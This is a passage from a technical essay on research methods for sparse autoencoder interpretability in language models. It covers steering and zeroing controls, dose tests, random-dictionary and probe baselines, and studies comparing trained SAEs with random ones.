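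A possible confound is that the tokens in famous names are easier to predict. Ferrando and colleagues dismiss this because the latents' activations hardly correlate with token probability. For the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, the correlation is 0.067. But this latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any correlation small. If its activation were the same whenever it fired, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that those tokens are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. The confound is much less of a concern for the unknown-entity latent, which had a correlation of zero.

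The intervention experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse almost every question, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about an invented player, but made up an answer when steered. Because the sparse autoencoder was trained on the base model, these results show that the directions it found still affect the model's behavior after chat training.

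The dose was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation vector itself. If the direction is perpendicular to the activation, such a push turns the activation by 63 degrees. The stronger evidence therefore comes from a removal test, in which they changed every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction $d$:

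$$W' = (I - d\,d^{\top})\,W.$$

Refusals fell sharply. Projecting $d$ out of the activations removes more than zeroing the latent would, because it also removes what other latents and the reconstruction error contribute along $d$.

The control was steering with ten random latents at the same layer and dose. The experiment also measured how much later layers attend to the entity's name, which they must do for the model to recall facts about the entity. The table shows how many of the ten random latents each entity latent significantly beat.

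| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second-best unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B beat nine of the ten. Effects on refusal were also weaker in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries from Llama Scope, the known-entity latent didn't reduce refusals at all. There is good evidence that the unknown-entity direction has a causal role, but weaker evidence for the known-entity direction.

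### One latent at several doses

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with latents near the top of their ranking, which favours latents more active on introspective answers than on practical ones. They tested a single latent, three latents together and random directions, each at several doses.

One latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because its strongest examples contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Each column below covers 96 answers to questions about the model's identity. Diversity is the ratio of distinct words to total words, relative to unsteered answers.

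| Dose | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

At a dose of +500, the model dropped the disclaimers and wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection", which shouldn't happen if the direction simply controlled disclaimers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the latent within its usual range of activation, not along the whole direction. The strongest examples come only from that range, so a label based on them can't cover doses beyond it.

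The evidence from Qwen is weak because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Steering a similar latent at −200 cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, with almost no loss of diversity. But the label already implies that subtracting the direction should reduce disclaimers, so here the label is more incomplete than wrong.

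The original Qwen label may also have been poor. Two LLM labellers, given the latent's strongest examples but not the original label, both described introspective reflection, which fits the contemplative answers at +500 quite well. We can't tell from the study how common the problem is. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents flagged one more candidate, which turned out to be repeated tokens.

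### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For the interpretability score, an LLM described each latent and then predicted which new texts would activate it. For the steering score, an LLM judged whether steered answers contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

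The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 near 50, and close to zero or negative among the two densest groups. The study averaged scores within each SAE, so it doesn't show whether the clearly labelled latents in a single SAE steer better than the others.

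Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, out of a maximum of 2. They report that the link between interpretability and steering vanished after this selection, but the correlation they give (−0.07) is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score afterwards. A dictionary that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this correlation could vanish even if interpretable dictionaries still steered better.

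The quality of a latent's label is only weak evidence about whether intervening on the latent will have an effect, so a bad label is a weak reason to skip the test.

### Controls for an intervention

The researcher should repeat the intervention on random latents as a control, because any large enough push changes a model's answers. For zeroing, the control latents should fire about as often as the candidate on the same prompts, since zeroing a silent latent does nothing, and the vectors removed should be of similar length. For steering, using the same $\alpha$ makes the added vectors equal in length, but the firing rates should still be similar because frequent latents may affect the output more. Ferrando and colleagues matched the layer and the strength of the intervention but not the firing rate.

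The number of controls also matters because it limits how small the p-value can be. A candidate with a larger effect than all ten random latents has a rank-based p-value of $1/11 \approx 0.09$, the smallest possible with ten controls.

The researcher should test several doses, both positive and negative, and compare each with the latent's natural activations. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study, the top-ranked latent's mean activation differed by about 12 between introspective and practical answers, so a dose of 500 is roughly 40 times that difference. Ferrando and colleagues chose their dose on separate validation questions, which avoids picking the one that happens to work best on the test.

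**General damage.** Steering can remove a behaviour just by breaking the model, and common detectors miss this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's detector looked for very short answers and for words or characters repeated in a row. In one test on practical prompts, it flagged none of the answers, although their diversity was only 35% of normal. Measuring the text's likelihood under the unsteered model works no better, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Useful checks are diversity measured on answers of equal length, accuracy on unrelated questions, and fluency as judged by someone who doesn't know which answers were steered.

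Here is how the results might look for a latent that passes:

| Intervention (invented numbers) | Working shown, step-by-step prompts | Working shown, answer-only prompts | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 70% |
| Candidate at zero | 60% | 4% | 69% |
| Random latents at zero | 94% | 5% | 69% |
| Candidate, moderate dose | 96% | 55% | 67% |
| Random latents, moderate dose | 94% | 7% | 66% |
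| Candidate, high dose | 40% | 20% | 22% |

The high dose mostly breaks the model. With only that row, the researcher might conclude that the latent suppresses reasoning.

Each of the five candidate latents gets one zeroing test and four dose tests on each of two outcomes. That makes 50 tests, so the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/50 = 0.001. When a candidate is ranked against n random latents, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching this cutoff requires at least 999 random latents. Fixing one dose in advance reduces the total to 20 tests and raises the cutoff to 0.0025, for which 399 random latents are enough.

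### When nothing happens

If zeroing one latent has no measurable effect, the model can do the task without that latent's contribution when everything else stays in place, but the feature may still be relevant.

Splitting makes the effect of any single latent small. In the earlier example, ten latents share a feature and exactly one of them fires on each prompt that has it. If zeroing an unsplit latent would stop the working on 60 prompts, zeroing one of the ten would stop it on about six. She should look at the prompts on which the latent fires, and zero the whole group $G$ together:

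$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in G} z_j d_j.$$

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives a related reason to steer with groups of latents. Across several methods and tasks, choosing only the latents with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal. Latents whose directions resembled a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, so adding split neighbours could improve the selection.

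Zeroing one latent can have no effect if another latent is redundant with it. Suppose the model shows its working whenever two latents together contribute more than 1, and each contributes 1.5. Zeroing either one leaves 1.5, so the model stops showing its working only if both are zeroed. The reconstruction error can also sustain the behavior, because the zeroing formula leaves that error in place. If removing a latent's whole direction from the weights has an effect but zeroing the latent doesn't, the latent probably captures only part of what the model uses.

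Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen claim to have found redundancy of this kind. Subtracting 500 units of any one of three latents left recipes and other practical answers intact, but subtracting all three filled 7 of 72 answers with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in place of an ingredient's quantity. Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other sets of three latents never produced them, though they damaged the answers in other ways.

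However, the joint push was nearly twice as long as the single one. When a single latent got a push about as long as the joint one, 1 of 90 answers had such codes, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, at matched strength, negative steering with one latent did about as much damage as with three. The ranking also favoured latents that are less active on practical answers, so zeroing them there might have changed little. Subtracting a large fixed amount can show that one push disrupts the model less than another, but not that recipes depend on these latents.

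Before interpreting a null result, the researcher should check that intervening at the chosen layer and tokens can have an effect. She can do this by adding the full difference between the two conditions' mean activations to the answer-only prompts at the same layer and tokens. If even this doesn't make the model show its working, she may be intervening in the wrong place, and a single latent's failure to do so there is very weak evidence that the latent doesn't matter.

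## Comparing the result with random dictionaries and simpler methods

An SAE is only one way to compare two conditions. The researcher could also subtract the mean activations of the answer-only prompts from those of the step-by-step prompts, count the words in each set, or ask an LLM to read both sets and describe the difference. She could also repeat her analysis with single neurons or random directions in place of latents. If one of these gives the same result, the result may still be true, but she can't attribute it to features the SAE learned.

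### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs do better than random baselines. (Galichin and several of the others had earlier reported the reasoning latents in DeepSeek-R1.) They started with artificial data with known features, drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and building each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE on this data with the correct width and L0.

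When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four kinds of SAE then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

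These data are unusually crowded, with 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add interference of about $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ to the score of each absent feature. About 40 absent features would then score above 1, twice as many as are present. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, which has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives interference of about 0.21, and absent features would almost never score above 1. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK learned the directions when all the features were equally common.

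Korznikov and colleagues also tested their SAEs on that benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs did worst, with an average similarity to the known features of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs did best of the kinds they tested. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs, none of them TopK, on the same data and reports similarities of 0.56 to 0.79. The two teams measured similarity slightly differently, but a disagreement this large suggests that the results depend heavily on how each team trained its SAEs.

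### How random the baselines are

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen Decoder** keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value and trains the encoder.
- **Frozen Encoder** keeps the encoder rows random and trains the decoder and the activation threshold.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder** trains everything, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

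The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing test measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
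|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure is from whichever baseline scored best on that test. The probing score is from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and neither came close to trained SAEs on both tests.

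The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. If $d_0$ is a latent's starting direction, its final direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, $d_0$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so $u$ can point almost exactly at the feature and give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 to it. That would count as a match under the 0.4 cutoff that Leask and colleagues used for Gemma Scope. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, but this rules out only close alignment. Their better evidence is that the scores fell only a little when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of 0.31. Probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

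Both decoder baselines have trained encoders, which matters more for comparing conditions. The interpretability and probing tests use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Good scores on these tests therefore show that a latent can activate on a recognizable kind of text even if its decoder direction is mostly random. The Frozen Decoder wasn't entirely random, since the main results used starting directions drawn with the same covariance as real activations.

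The Frozen Encoder comes closest to a random version of the step-by-step comparison. Labels predicted firing with an accuracy above 0.7 for only about 30% of its latents, while the average accuracy for trained latents was 0.90. It did better on the probing test, which picks the latent whose mean activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, much as the researcher picks hers. Across two kinds of SAE and three model layers, its best latents kept roughly 60% to 80% of the trained SAEs' advantage over guessing. A latent that separates two conditions moderately well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned a relevant feature, because a search through 73,728 random directions also finds some that do so.

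Still, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on probing and editing, so "match" overstates these results. The probing test is also noisy. Chanin ran it repeatedly on one SAE and found that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A version with 113 datasets instead of five needs a difference of only 0.004, so it would be better for repeating the comparison.

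The editing results are even less informative at the other two layers, layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Every dictionary there scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether or not it was trained. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One dictionary that failed to train and explained none of the variance still scored 0.485.

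The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version claims only that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This weaker claim fits the evidence better.

Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that SAEs get most of their accuracy by slightly adjusting random directions. In one training run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the steps, when most of its directions had barely moved. But later training may matter more for the latents than for the reconstruction. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that in a small model, the reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the level for random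 dictionaries. In Pythia-410M, the similarity reached more than four times the random level. Frozen random directions from different seeds would match only by chance, so those baselines would fail a test of whether latents reappear across seeds.

### Random language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on the activations of models with random weights, and the latents got interpretability scores similar to those of latents from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high scores with a randomized GPT-2, although its latents didn't reappear across seeds.

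This is less surprising given that a random transformer still passes information about each token from layer to layer. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* notes that the three example latents from random models in the appendix all responded to single tokens. A latent for the word "step" could therefore get an excellent interpretability score in an untrained model, which has learned nothing about reasoning.

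### Probes, prompts and mean differences

Three studies from 2025 compared SAEs with simple methods that use labelled examples. Chanin summarizes them as follows:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that classifiers built on a few latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations. They tested scarce data, wrong labels, and new data that differed from the training data.
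- Wu, Arora and colleagues created AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection. Steering with SAE latents worked less well than prompting the model or adding a difference of mean activations.
- Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions on a safety-related probing task. Their report announced that the team was giving SAE research a lower priority.

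The probing result isn't surprising, because logistic regression fits a direction to separate the labelled examples, while the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose the labels. Even in synthetic data where each feature was a single direction, linear probes identified features better than SAE latents. The steering result may partly reflect which latents people chose, since Arad and colleagues found that latents selected for their effect on the output steer much better.

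A newer result is more favourable to SAEs, though it doesn't show an advantage for them. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) predicted clinical trial outcomes from written protocols, using either named SAE latents or the raw activations from the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On four tasks, the differences in accuracy ranged from −1.1 to +2.0 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. The SAE classifiers could use many latents and how strongly each one activated, so they lost less information than a classifier limited to a few latents.

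### Discovering and detecting

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) respond to the negative results by arguing that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. In AxBench and the probing studies, someone had already named the concept and collected labelled examples of it. A method that learns from those examples has an advantage, but it can't be used to find a concept that nobody has labelled.

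The step-by-step experiment falls between these two cases. The researcher knows which prompts belong to which condition, so she can train a probe that tells them apart, and it will probably do so better than any single latent. But the probe gives her one direction with no description. With an SAE, she can split that direction into parts that have labels. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two conditions' mean activations, $\Delta z_j$ the difference in latent $j$'s mean activation, and $\Delta e$ the difference in mean reconstruction error, then

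$$\Delta = \sum_j \Delta z_j\, d_j + \Delta e.$$

The decoder bias cancels, so this is exact if all the means use the same tokens and weights. The share of the mean difference that a list $L$ of latents accounts for is

$$\frac{\Delta \cdot \sum_{j \in L} \Delta z_j\, d_j}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

Suppose this share is 0.45 for her 40 latents, 0.30 for all the other latents and 0.25 for the reconstruction error. Her latents then account for a little less than half of the mean difference, and the dictionary doesn't capture a quarter of it. A share can be negative or above 1 when the contributions of different latents cancel, so she should report all three numbers.

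Baselines are still needed when an SAE is used for discovery. An LLM that reads both sets of texts can also discover differences, and in the film-genre test of dataset diffing, GPT-5 did so better than the SAE. But the LLM doesn't have access to the model's activations, so it is a baseline only for claims about the text. Random directions are a more serious baseline for claims about activations, because a person or an LLM can often find a plausible label for them too.

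### SAE latents, neurons and random directions on one task

Shen also compared SAE latents with neurons and random directions. The main task was to predict whether a registered clinical trial would finish or stop early. Shen used the Goodfire SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 65,536 latents, and drew the same number of random directions. On each token, Shen kept the 24 largest activations from the SAE and from the random dictionary, and the two largest of the 4,096 neurons, which is a similar fraction. (The "neurons" here are the coordinates of the activation vector, with negative values set to zero.)

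| Test | SAE latents | Random directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled attributes detected well (F1 above 0.5), out of 167 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Names that passed a test on strong activations | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that passed a test with weak activations included | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy for trial completion | 64.8% | 62.9% | 56.9% |

The SAE had no clear advantage over random directions for prediction. The difference in accuracy was 1.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.9. In a second task, predicting the number of participants, a model using 408 random directions had about the same error as one using 107 SAE latents. A large set of random directions can keep most of the information in an activation, even if no single direction means anything.

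The first row of the table is the best evidence for the SAE. The attributes are properties such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse, which experts marked in the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best unit of each kind on half the trials and scored it on the other half. The SAE and the random dictionary had the same number of units, so that number can't explain why the SAE detected three times as many attributes.

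The naming results are harder to interpret because the SAE classifier could use only latents whose names had passed an earlier test, while the classifiers for neurons and random directions had no such filter. Only 16% of the SAE latents that Shen named had passed that test. The two tests differ, so we can't compare that figure directly with the 20% for random directions, but the filter probably accounts for part of the gap. The neurons may also have been at a disadvantage, because keeping only two per token left just 96 that appeared in 1% to 50% of the protocols.

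### Four baselines for a comparison

The researcher can run four baselines without training another SAE. They mostly use prompts and activations she already has.

| Baseline | Result that would be a problem | Conclusion it could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled condition labels | The procedure reports about as many latents as with the true labels | The conditions differ by more than chance |
| Random dictionary of equal width and L0 | Its best units separate the conditions as well, and their labels are as accurate | The SAE's learned latents reveal something that arbitrary directions don't |
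| Mean-difference probe | It succeeds on held-out prompts when no latent does | The conditions don't differ inside the model |
| Mean-difference probe | It predicts or steers better than the listed latents | The SAE is the best tool for prediction or steering |
| Word frequencies | One word separates the conditions as well as the latent, which no longer differs once that word is held constant | The latent responds to more than wording |

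**Shuffled labels.** She shuffles the labels within pairs and reruns the whole procedure, including any step that used the labels to choose a setting. The permutation test already shuffles labels to compute the p-values, but rerunning everything also catches mistakes elsewhere in the code.

To build a **random dictionary**, she draws 32,768 random unit vectors. She subtracts the mean activation on ordinary text from the activations, which removes any constant offset, and takes their dot products with these vectors. She then pairs each vector with one of the SAE's latents and sets its threshold so that the two fire equally often on ordinary text. This matches both the SAE's L0 and its mix of rare and common units. Chanin used a similar control, an SAE with random weights and a threshold tuned to the original L0. A stricter version draws the directions with the covariance of real activations,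 as Korznikov and colleagues did for their Frozen Decoder.

She should expect many random directions to differ between the conditions. Suppose the mean activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions differ by a vector of length 1.28. The difference along a typical random direction is then $1.28/\sqrt{4{,}096} = 0.02$. If prompt averages along that direction have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, or about 2.4 standard errors with 300 independent prompts per condition. Ignoring the thresholds, about 17% of random directions would have p-values below 0.00025, which is more than 1,300 out of 8,000. A long list of significant latents is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned anything relevant. She would learn more by comparing the best ROC-AUC on held-out prompts for latents and random directions, and by labeling both in the same way and comparing how well the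 labels predict new activations.

**A mean-difference probe.** She computes $\Delta$ on the prompts she used for selection, then scores each held-out prompt by the dot product of $\Delta$ with its mean activation. For steering, she can repeat the earlier test that added $\Delta$ to the answer-only prompts, this time rescaling $\Delta$ to the length of the vector she adds for a latent. If the probe predicts and steers better than her latents, as the earlier studies suggest it will, the latents can still help describe the difference.

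**Word frequencies.** She treats each word as a latent that fires when the word is present, and applies the same test and correction. The requests use different words by design, so the useful comparison is between a latent and its closest word. If the latent for "worked solutions" fires on the same prompts as the word "step", she can compare conditions separately among prompts with and without that word. If she pools only over the problem's tokens, which are the same in both conditions, she can't detect a wording effect from word counts and still needs the paraphrase test.
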